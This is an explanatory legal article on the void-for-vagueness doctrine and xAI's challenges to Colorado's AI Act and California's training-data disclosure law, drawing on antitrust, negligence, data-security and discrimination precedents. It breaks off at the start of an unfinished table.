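# Are state AI laws unconstitutionally vague? The objection, the replies and the remedies

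## What makes a law unconstitutionally vague, and why is the objection raised against AI laws?

A statute is void for vagueness if it does not give people fair notice of what it requires or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they like. The doctrine comes from the due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which bar the federal government and the states from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Many of the best-known cases concern vagrancy, street protest and other police matters.

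AI companies now raise the same objection against state AI laws. These laws tend to impose open-ended duties, such as taking "reasonable care" that an AI system does not discriminate. The companies say they cannot tell how much testing or disclosure is enough, and that a hostile official could always find a violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument against Colorado's AI law in a federal lawsuit in April 2026.

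### The two tests

The first test is fair notice. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence "a reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited". Companies are entitled to the same notice. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), a case about indecency on television, the Court applied the test to broadcasters and called fair notice a fundamental principle that covers "persons or entities".

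The second test is whether a law invites arbitrary enforcement. A law can fail this test even if most people know roughly what it is about. In United States v. Williams (2008), the Court described such a law as "so standardless that it authorizes or encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement". The worry is that the legislature has let whoever brings the case decide what is illegal.

A Florida vagrancy ordinance failed both tests in *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). Among other things, it criminalized wandering from place to place without a lawful purpose. The Court found that the ordinance gave no fair notice, covered normally innocent conduct, and left the police almost unfettered discretion.

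Four months later, the Court upheld the ordinance in *Grayned* despite its inexact wording. It prohibited anyone next to a school from willfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb the peace or good order" of a session. The justices read those words in the context of a school, where there is a normal routine and people can tell when a noise is about to disrupt it. They added that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language".

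In Williams, the Court upheld a federal ban on offering child pornography and drew another distinction that matters for AI laws. A law is vague when it leaves unclear what fact must be proved, which the Court called "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". Difficulty in proving that fact in a hard case does not make the law vague.

### How strict the tests are

Courts apply these tests more strictly to some laws than to others. The framework comes from *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), in which a shop challenged an Illinois village's ordinance before the village had enforced it. The ordinance required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The shop lost in a unanimous decision, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*.

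Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion gives several reasons for leniency. Economic regulation gets a looser test because businesses plan their conduct, can be expected to look up the law, and can often ask an agency what it means. Civil penalties require less precision than criminal ones because the consequences of a misunderstanding are less severe. Requiring that the violator acted knowingly (scienter) also helps a law survive, because it protects people who break the law by accident. But perhaps the most important factor is whether the law threatens constitutional rights. If it interferes with free speech, the stricter test applies.

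The village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", which weakened the case for leniency, but Marshall found the ordinance clear enough even under a fairly strict test. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls the categories "blunt", and they do sort laws by label more than by what is at stake for the defendant.

Justice Neil Gorsuch challenged the distinction between civil and criminal laws in Sessions v. Dimaya (2018). The government wanted to deport a permanent resident under a statute whose reach depended on the phrase "crime of violence". Deportation is formally a civil matter, but four justices applied the strict test because deportation is so severe. Gorsuch cast the fifth vote against the statute and went further, saying he saw no good reason to accept less notice from any law merely because it is civil. He reasoned that due process protects property as well as liberty,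 and that modern civil penalties, such as confiscatory fines and the loss of a professional license, are often harsher than the punishment for minor crimes. No other justice joined that opinion, so Hoffman Estates still governs, but a company facing large civil fines could make the same argument.

The outcome can also depend on whether the challenge is as-applied or facial. An as-applied challenge argues that the law was unclear about the plaintiff's own conduct. The Court decided *Fox* on this basis. It set aside the Federal Communications Commission's orders sanctioning broadcasters because the Commission had announced its policy only after the programs aired, but it did not strike down the policy. A facial challenge, which argues that the law is invalid in general, is harder to win. Under *Hoffman Estates*, where no constitutionally protected conduct is at stake, the plaintiff must show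 that the law is vague in all its applications, and a plaintiff whose conduct the law plainly covers cannot argue that it is vague as applied to others. The Court relaxed the "all applications" rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a sentencing case, holding that a provision can be unconstitutionally vague even if it clearly covers some conduct. It is less certain how much this helps a business challenging a civil regulation.

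### What Colorado's law required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services.

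Developers of such systems had to use "reasonable care" to shield residents from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantages a person or group because of race, sex, age, disability or another listed ground. Developers also had to give their business customers information about training data, intended uses and known risks, and publish a statement on how they managed those risks. If they learned that a system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, they had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list a risk management program, impact assessments and notices to consumers among the duties of deployers, the Act's term for companies using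 the systems.

A violation of the Act counted as an unfair trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000. Colorado's consumer protection statute treats each affected consumer or transaction as a separate violation, so a tool that unlawfully screened out 500 job applicants could in theory cost its maker $10 million. Only the attorney general could sue, and he could also write rules to implement the Act.

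This law mostly meets the Hoffman Estates criteria for the lenient test, because it is economic regulation and its penalties are civil. But it only partly requires knowledge. A developer was responsible for risks it knew about and also for risks it should have foreseen, which is an ordinary negligence standard.

### xAI's vagueness count

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, contains six counts. Two concern interstate commerce, two free speech and one equal protection. Count V, the vagueness count, is short: twelve paragraphs out of 201.

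xAI starts by asking for the strict test. It quotes Fox to say that courts must adhere rigorously to the vagueness requirements when speech is involved, and Baggett v. Bullitt (1964) to say that unclear laws lead speakers to avoid more speech than the law forbids. It also cites NAACP v. Button (1963), which requires laws touching on speech to be written with "narrow specificity", and argues that Colorado's law is not. The vagueness claims in these three cases came from broadcasters, state employees told to swear loyalty oaths, and a civil rights organization. xAI also cites Williams and Grayned, but the Court upheld the challenged wording in both.

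The complaint then goes through the Act's terms, beginning with "algorithmic discrimination". xAI objects that the Act doesn't give fair notice of whose perception counts when it refers to a person's "actual or perceived" race or religion, how "treatment" differs from "impact", or how either relates to the established legal tests. The word "unlawful" in the definition is a partial answer, because it refers to existing discrimination law. In another count, xAI argues that this law is a sufficient safeguard, since federal and Colorado statutes already prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the areas the Act covers. That makes it awkward to argue that a term borrowing from those statutes is unintelligible.

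The objection to "historical discrimination" is stronger. The Act exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI asks how far back this history goes, whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, and which traits count toward diversity. The passages xAI quotes do not settle these questions, and the objection is again about fair notice. But the phrase is part of an exemption, so the uncertainty affects only developers that rely on it. They would be unsure how much protection they had, which is a smaller problem than not knowing what the law prohibits.

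xAI's objection to "substantial factor" is about breadth rather than vagueness. The Act's definition included any use of AI to generate content that then served as a basis for a consequential decision, and xAI calls this so amorphous that it covers "virtually all uses of AI systems". Such a broad law may be unwise, but people can tell that it applies to them. xAI itself pleads that Grok is a high-risk system, because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it in underwriting. xAI's complaint also omits the first half of the definition, which required the AI output to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome.

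In Count V, xAI spends one paragraph on "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable". It calls the terms "undefined and uncertain" but cites no case in which a court found them too vague. This is thin for what was the Act's central duty. The practical worry appears in another count, where the company writes that it cannot tell at what point rebalancing a model would satisfy the duty. That is a real difficulty for an engineer. The Act did give some help, which Count V does not mention. In an enforcement action, a developer that had met the Act's disclosure requirements and any rules had a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

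Developers had to give their customers "high-level summaries" of the types of training data and a "general statement" of foreseeable and harmful uses. xAI asks how high-level the summaries had to be, and how general the statement. A "credible report" of discrimination could also trigger the duty to notify the attorney general, and xAI asks whether one consumer's complaint is enough or, if not, how many are needed. These are all objections about fair notice. If a court follows Williams, many of them seem to me to fail, because it may be hard to judge whether a given report is credible, but it is fairly clear what fact has to be judged. The question about the summaries is more open, because the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough. A rule or a model form would help more with that than a lawsuit.

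xAI raises arbitrary enforcement only in the last two paragraphs. The attorney general writes the rules, decides what they mean and chooses whom to pursue, and xAI says this lets him enforce the law "arbitrarily against his political opponents". The company could not give an example, since the Act was not yet in force. The Act also has a single enforcer, whereas in Jacksonville any police officer could make an arrest. xAI treats the power to issue rules as proof that the legislature left the law unfinished, but under Hoffman Estates, the chance to get clarification from an agency is a reason to be lenient with a business regulation.

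Much therefore depends on whether the Act restricts speech. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, David Inserra (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for the strict test. He compares a developer's choices about training data to those of a newspaper's editorial board and predicts that developers will restrict lawful output to be safe. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes the National Association of Attorneys General, which describes the Act as aimed at predictive systems that make decisions, "not newer generative artificial intelligence". xAI's own examples blur that distinction, because a general-purpose chatbot can rank job applicants. But they also weaken the link to speech, because the uses that bring Grok under the Act are decisions about hiring, lending and medical care, which look more like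 commerce than like a newspaper's opinion page. If a judge agrees, Count V has to succeed under the lenient test, and its best argument would be Gorsuch's view of civil penalties.

xAI does not say in Count V whether its challenge is facial or as-applied. It asks the court to declare the whole Act vague, which is facial relief, but to block enforcement only against itself. Since it sued before the Act took effect, there was no enforcement decision to examine.

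### The course of the case

The United States joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. The Justice Department's complaint, as summarized in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), has two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause, and does not adopt the vagueness argument. The first count is that liability for statistical disparities pushes developers to discriminate deliberately to even out the numbers. The second is that the diversity exemption permits such discrimination outright.

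Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement, with the state's agreement. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the order as "blocking the state from enforcing" the Act, which is accurate but could be misread as a win for xAI. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, cites saved costs and judicial efficiency and takes no position on the constitutional claims. It bars the attorney general from opening investigations or enforcement actions over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, and it covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI must file its motion for the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

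Colorado then replaced the Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the original was never implemented. The privacy group EPIC says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because many of the challenged provisions are gone.

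No court has ruled on the vagueness count. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the rules for the new law were still an interim draft at a public hearing on October 26, so xAI's 28 days had not begun by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on November 16, shows no injunction motion or amended complaint, only a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The defendant will also change, because Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed Philip Weiser as attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. If xAI goes ahead, it will have to rewrite Count V for a different statute.

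## What have courts decided about vague terms in technology laws?

No judge has ruled on xAI's vagueness claim in Colorado, but the company made a similar claim against California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge, refused to block that law. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on a California law meant to protect children online. It kept five provisions blocked because they were probably too vague. Both rulings were on preliminary injunctions, so the courts considered only who was likely to win.

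### X.AI v. Bonta: a summary of training data

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. Developers must post "a high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering twelve topics. The topics include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright, and when the developers collected it. Popular AI notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the law contains no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its general statute on unfair competition.

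xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Its main complaints were that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. Vagueness fills about two of the 25 pages of argument in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company wrote that it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant "100 words or 100 pages". It did not know if a "dataset" was each collection it had downloaded or something as broad as all public information on the internet. One of the twelve topics is how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and xAI asked whether it had to reveal how it values particular datasets or could just write that the data makes its models better.

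Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces Bernal's answers at length. He conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but the law follows the phrase with a precise list of topics for developers to cover. The Supreme Court similarly used the school setting to interpret the noise ordinance in Grayned.

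Bernal then turned to "dataset" and "data point". He observed that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. This only partly answers xAI's objection, because xAI was asking how finely to divide its data, and people can use the word correctly without knowing that. The law is more helpful about data points, since it lets developers give their number in general ranges.

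xAI also objected that the summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer that covers all twelve cannot be sure it has finished. Bernal relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit holding that criteria are not vague merely because a law lists no factors. If a law with no list can be clear enough, he reasoned, a law with an incomplete list probably is too. That is a fair inference, but an open list matters more in a duty to disclose than in a test that a judge applies. A judge can weigh an extra factor when it comes up, whereas a developer has to decide beforehand what else to publish.

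Bernal did not decide some other questions. The law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI says is a much larger set. He wanted evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the two words. xAI had also asked whether developers must report on systems they license from others. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems, and he noted that the company had been clear about bringing "an as-applied, not facial, challenge".

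Bernal's description does not match the motion, in which xAI argued that AB 2013 is vague "both facially and as applied to xAI". Due process was the only ground on which xAI challenged the law on its face. Its speech and trade secret claims were as-applied only, so the description fits them better. The company may also have narrowed its position after filing the motion. In any case, the point affected only the question about licensed systems, and Hoffman Estates makes it hard to rely on other companies' cases even in a facial challenge.

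Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal faulting xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also wrote in the ruling that evidence might emerge that would require a different result on vagueness.

xAI appealed on March 17, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. In its opening brief, the company called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Vagueness is still one of its arguments, but much of the dispute is about speech. The brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), for example, argues that courts should review transparency laws of this kind leniently under the First Amendment.

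The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Bernal has paused his proceedings during the appeal, and the law remains in force. OpenAI and xAI have posted summaries that name broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. So developers have found a workable reading of "high-level", though the state could still decide that these summaries don't give enough detail and sue.

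### NetChoice v. Bonta: the well-being of a child

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 regulates how online businesses design their services and treat the personal data of users under 18. It is not an AI statute. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect.

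In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel lifted most of an injunction that had blocked the whole Act. Judge Milan Smith's opinion left the injunction in place for four restrictions on the use of data and one on "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose.

The first data restriction forbids a business from using a child's personal information in ways it knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". California argued that these words have a plain meaning, roughly meaningful harm to a child's health and happiness. Its examples included using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco or gambling. Smith replied that these were extreme cases, and that the Act gave businesses no guidance on whether the harder cases of "sleep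 loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" count.

The Act's reference to detriment to "a child" added to the problem, because Smith read it as applying to any single child. On that reading, a company with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. He agreed with NetChoice that this made subjective enforcement especially likely, so the provision raised problems under both tests for vagueness.

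The other three data restrictions limit profiling and the collection and reuse of data, with an exception if a business can show a compelling reason why the practice is in the "best interests of children". California pointed out that its family courts use almost the same phrase to decide custody. Smith accepted that the phrase is clear there, but only because a family judge looks at one child and a detailed record of that child's life. A business would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. He held that without such a record, the phrase does not give enough notice. The ruling makes it harder for a state to defend a term just by showing that another field of law uses it.

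California's last argument was that businesses were safe because they were liable only for harm they knew about or had reason to know about. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case about pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine. The question there was whether a seller had reasonable cause to believe that buyers would use it to make illegal drugs. The answer depends on what the seller knew, and the meaning of making illegal drugs is clear. But a company could know that children sleep less because of its app and still not know whether lost sleep is "materially detrimental". A knowledge requirement does not help much when it is unclear what the company has to know. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in Williams.

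The dark patterns provision failed for the same reason. The Act defines "dark pattern", but the provision also uses "materially detrimental", and the definition doesn't distinguish serious harms from trivial ones.

Smith applied the doctrine strictly. He did not discuss the leniency that Hoffman Estates allows for economic regulation, although the Act regulates businesses and its penalties are civil. He also ruled against the provisions on their face even though California could name conduct they clearly covered. The old "all applications" rule, taken literally, would have required him to reject the facial challenge. The ruling therefore makes facial challenges to business regulation look easier to win than Hoffman Estates suggests, at least in the Ninth Circuit's states. Colorado is in another circuit, so the opinion can persuade judges there but does not bind them.

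### Why the two cases came out differently

The most important difference is what a company must know to comply with each law. AB 2013 requires a developer to describe data that it already has. This may be tedious, and the developer may be unsure how much detail to give, but the answers are in its own records. The design code requires a company to predict how a practice will affect children and then to judge whether the effect is bad enough, a judgment that even a perfect prediction would not settle.

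The list in AB 2013 also helped, because it addressed the phrase in doubt. The design code's definition covered a different term from the one in doubt. A list of the harms that count as "materially detrimental" would have made the case much closer.

Whether a law regulates speech does not explain these results and, if anything, would suggest the opposite ones. AB 2013 requires companies to publish statements, which is a reason to apply the stricter test. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, but he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its First Amendment claim. The design code provisions are about data and interfaces. The trial judge had found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its free speech claims against them, and the Ninth Circuit blocked them for vagueness without deciding that they restricted speech. It did quote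 the Supreme Court's call in Fox for "rigorous adherence" in speech cases, so it is hard to tell how strict a test it meant to apply. The ruling is still encouraging for AI companies, since they may be able to win on vagueness without first persuading a judge that an AI model's output is speech.

The courts also treated evidence differently. Bernal wanted evidence of how the industry uses its terms, while Smith's panel decided the vagueness claims from the text of the Act. The panel was strict about evidence on the First Amendment claims, and it sent back NetChoice's challenge to an age estimation requirement partly because the record contained too little evidence. A reasonable explanation for the different approaches to vagueness is that engineers could testify about what "dataset" means in their field, but "well-being" has no equivalent trade usage.

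### Other rulings on platform laws

Three other federal rulings have decided vagueness claims against laws on social media or app stores, and the challengers won two of them.

The companies' one loss came on August 5, 2026, in Meta v. Bonta. California's SB 976 restricts the personalized feeds that social media companies show to minors. It sets a default limit of one hour a day, which only a "verified parent" can change. YouTube argued that the law was vague because it did not define "verified". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila first found that the companies had not shown that their personalized feeds were expressive, so he applied the ordinary vagueness test instead of the stricter one for speech. He then looked up "verify" in a legal dictionary, which defines it as proving or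 confirming that something is true. YouTube worried that many different procedures might count as verification, but Davila thought it was clear enough that a company must confirm that someone is the child's parent before changing the setting. xAI's question about 100 words or 100 pages is similar, because it also concerns how much a company must do to carry out a task it understands.

An Arkansas law met the same vagueness objection as the design code. It made social media platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behavior in minors. In April 2026, a federal judge found these provisions likely void for vagueness and blocked enforcement against NetChoice's members, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026). Under strict liability, a platform can break the law without knowing that it is doing any harm, so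 the Arkansas law lacked even the knowledge requirement that California relied on.

The Texas ruling is harder to reconcile with X.AI v. Bonta. In December 2025, a federal court blocked a law on age verification in app stores and found parts of it vague, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) reports. One provision made developers liable for "knowingly misrepresenting" an app's age rating but gave no standards for assigning ratings. That resembles the problem with "well-being", since developers cannot know that a rating is wrong without a standard for the right one. Another provision required developers to give notice of "material changes" to how an app works, without defining the term. The court found this wording too vague even though developers only had to know about their own product and did not have to predict anything.

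AI laws use similar language. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a disclosure when they release an update that "materially changes" what a system does or how well it performs. The law does say that retraining and fine-tuning can qualify, and xAI did not challenge this wording in its motion. But a developer arguing that a term in an AI disclosure law is vague would find more support in the Texas decision than in what Bernal wrote.

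### What this means for chatbot laws

The design code ruling is most relevant to laws about chatbots and minors. If a state banned chatbots that damage a minor's "well-being", a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably find the ban as vague as the design code. A chatbot's effects might be even harder to predict than those of a social media feature. A social media company can study how a feature has affected its users, but a chatbot writes new replies in every conversation, and a remark that helps one teenager may upset another. A law that required a chatbot to tell minors that it is not human would be much safer from this objection, because the developer could check whether the chatbot does so.

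*The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) advises legislators to define terms like "best interests of children" clearly or leave them out. Johnson is a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the design code, so she wants such laws to survive. She reports that Vermont, South Carolina and Nebraska have already tightened the language in their own laws.

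## If "reasonable" is clear enough in tort, antitrust and discrimination law, is it clear enough for AI?

The usual reply to xAI is that much of American law is just as open-ended. Drivers must use reasonable care, companies must not unreasonably restrain trade, and an employer must justify a hiring test that screens out one race far more than another. Courts enforce all of these rules, but they have also struck down laws that depended on a "reasonable" price or profit. Whether a standard is clear enough therefore depends on whether people can learn roughly what it requires from something outside the statute, such as earlier cases or everyday experience.

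### Antitrust

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes conspiracies in restraint of trade a crime. In 1911, the Supreme Court read it to cover only undue restraints, which left businesspeople to work out what was undue. The officers of a turpentine company, accused of selling below cost and spreading false reports to ruin competitors, argued that this was too vague because an honest man could go to prison if a jury disagreed with him about which restraints were undue.

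The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law often makes "a man's fate" depend on how well he estimates a matter of degree. A driver who kills someone may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the driving was. The Court did reverse the officers' convictions, but only because of a mistake in the jury instructions.

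A year later, Holmes wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), which struck down Kentucky's antitrust law. Kentucky's courts had interpreted the law to allow companies to combine as long as they did not push prices above "real value", meaning the price under fair competition and normal conditions. International Harvester had raised its prices by 10 to 15 percent while labor costs rose by 27.5 percent and material costs by at least 20 percent. The state answered that the combination had saved the company more than that. The Court held that nobody could work out what a harvester would have cost "in an imaginary world" where the combination did not exist.

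*United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) concerned a wartime law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. A St. Louis grocer had been prosecuted over the price of sugar, including a 100-pound bag sold for $19.50. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the law set no standard, and its opinion reprinted conflicting instructions that trial judges had given. One told jurors to ignore any rise in the market price after the merchant bought the goods. Another said that a merchant could charge the current market value and that the original cost hardly mattered. A grocer who bought sugar before the price rose and sold it at the new market price could therefore be convicted under the first instruction but not under the second.

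The last of these cases concerned Colorado's 1913 antitrust law, which banned price-fixing in clear terms but exempted combinations that a business needed to earn "a reasonable profit". In *Cline v. Frink Dairy Co.* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a group of Denver dairies and held the whole statute void. To know whether they were breaking the law, the dairies would have had to decide whether milk could be sold profitably without a combination, and then what profit was reasonable for their own business.

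Holmes thought his two opinions were consistent, and the distinction he drew is still sound. Under the Sherman Act, courts judged what the defendants had actually done, and judges had been deciding which restraints of trade were acceptable long before Congress passed the Act. Kentucky's law made liability depend on a market that did not exist. In the grocery case, the judges did not even agree on what to measure. Courts avoid that problem under the Sherman Act by treating price-fixing as illegal whether or not the fixed price is reasonable.

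### Negligence

Negligence law has no list of what careful people do, so courts decide what counts as reasonable care case by case. They ask what harm a sensible person would have foreseen and what others in the same trade do. But following custom is not a complete defense. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs each lost a barge in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a safety device.

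Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a $50,000 audit of a hiring model would remove a one-in-ten chance of $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a developer that skips the audit is negligent. The formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the probability very precisely.

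Chief Justice William Howard Taft explained the dairies' win in *Cline* by contrasting their case with negligence. He wrote that everyone can fairly be expected to know how to avoid injuring their neighbors, but that a jury cannot safely judge whether a business decision was wise. Training an AI model falls somewhere between the two. Most people have no everyday experience of it, and a developer deciding how to rebalance a model's data makes a technical and commercial judgment. But courts also apply negligence to surgeons and engineers, whose work is just as unfamiliar to jurors, with the help of expert testimony.

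Colorado's 2024 Act differs from ordinary negligence in a more important way. Someone who sues for negligence must have suffered an injury, so the court has an actual accident to examine. The Act required developers to take reasonable care against risks, and its wording seems to have let the attorney general seek penalties before anyone had been harmed.

The 2015 sentencing case *Johnson v. United States* shows why this could matter. Samuel Johnson received 15 years under a law that increased sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the crime rather than consider what the offender had done. They had to decide, for example, whether a typical burglar enters an occupied house at night or an empty one during the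 day. The U.S. Supreme Court had tried to make sense of the clause in four cases since 2007 before it held the clause void. It added that it did not doubt laws that apply a term like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

An enforcement action under Colorado's Act would usually have avoided this problem, because a court could examine a particular model and the steps its developer took. The problem is more likely to arise with a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok, which has no typical customer. If the state had sued before any harm occurred, a judge might have had to imagine an ordinary use of Grok, much as judges had to imagine an ordinary burglary.

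### Data security

The closest technology precedent is the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card information from more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a statute that prohibits "unfair" business practices and does not mention computers. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

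The court rejected this with "little trouble". Under *Hoffman Estates*, Wyndham was entitled to only a low level of notice. Congress had also specified that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The court treated this as a cost-benefit test, much like Hand's. Some cases would be close, but a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct illegal.

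Wyndham's conduct made it an easy case. According to the FTC, one hotel's system had "micros" as both its username and its password, and the company had no firewall at critical points in its network. The FTC had published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of these practices. It had also brought a case against another company, CardSystems, with closely matching allegations. The judges admitted that it might be unfair to expect a business in 2008 to read FTC complaints, but Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them.

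The ruling helps Colorado, but it has limits. Wyndham mostly attacked the FTC's failure to explain its views, barely argued that the statute itself was vague, and did not properly raise arbitrary enforcement. The court was deciding whether the case could go forward, so it assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. A developer that had run several sensible bias tests but missed one would have a much better argument than a hotel company with no firewall.

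In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit vacated an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security program. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business group that had supported Wyndham in court, quotes the judges' complaint about "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges were discussing an order to one company, which the FTC would have had to enforce with clear and convincing evidence of a violation. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laboratory's negligence was an unfair practice. The case therefore does not show that a statute requiring reasonable care is void, but it suggests that a state that wins a case against a developer should ask for an order listing specific steps.

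### Discrimination

Discrimination law covers two kinds of conduct. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that hurts one group more than another without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote the doctrine into federal employment law in 1991.

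In a disparate impact case under that law, the worker must identify a practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a guideline for judging the size of a disparity in selection rates. It compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, and a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an AI tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67, which is below 0.8. The tool would have to select at least 48 women to meet the guideline.

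The guideline is a rule of thumb that can mislead in both directions. If the tool selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails, but the difference could easily be chance. If it selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. This matters for AI because one model may screen far more people than any human recruiter. A developer that meets the guideline has useful evidence but can still be held liable.

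The federal government has turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the federal employment commission moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for recipients of federal funds. When it joined xAI's case, one of its senior lawyers said laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

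This makes federal enforcement much less likely, but it does not make the doctrine less clear. The president cannot repeal the 1991 statute, and workers can still sue without the government's help. The xAI complaint also quotes Governor Polis's concern that Colorado's Act regulated results "regardless of intent". It did, but employment law had done the same for more than fifty years.

### Sorting Colorado's phrases

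These comparisons help some of the wording that xAI challenged and do nothing for the rest.

| Phrase in the 2024 Act | Source of its legal meaning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
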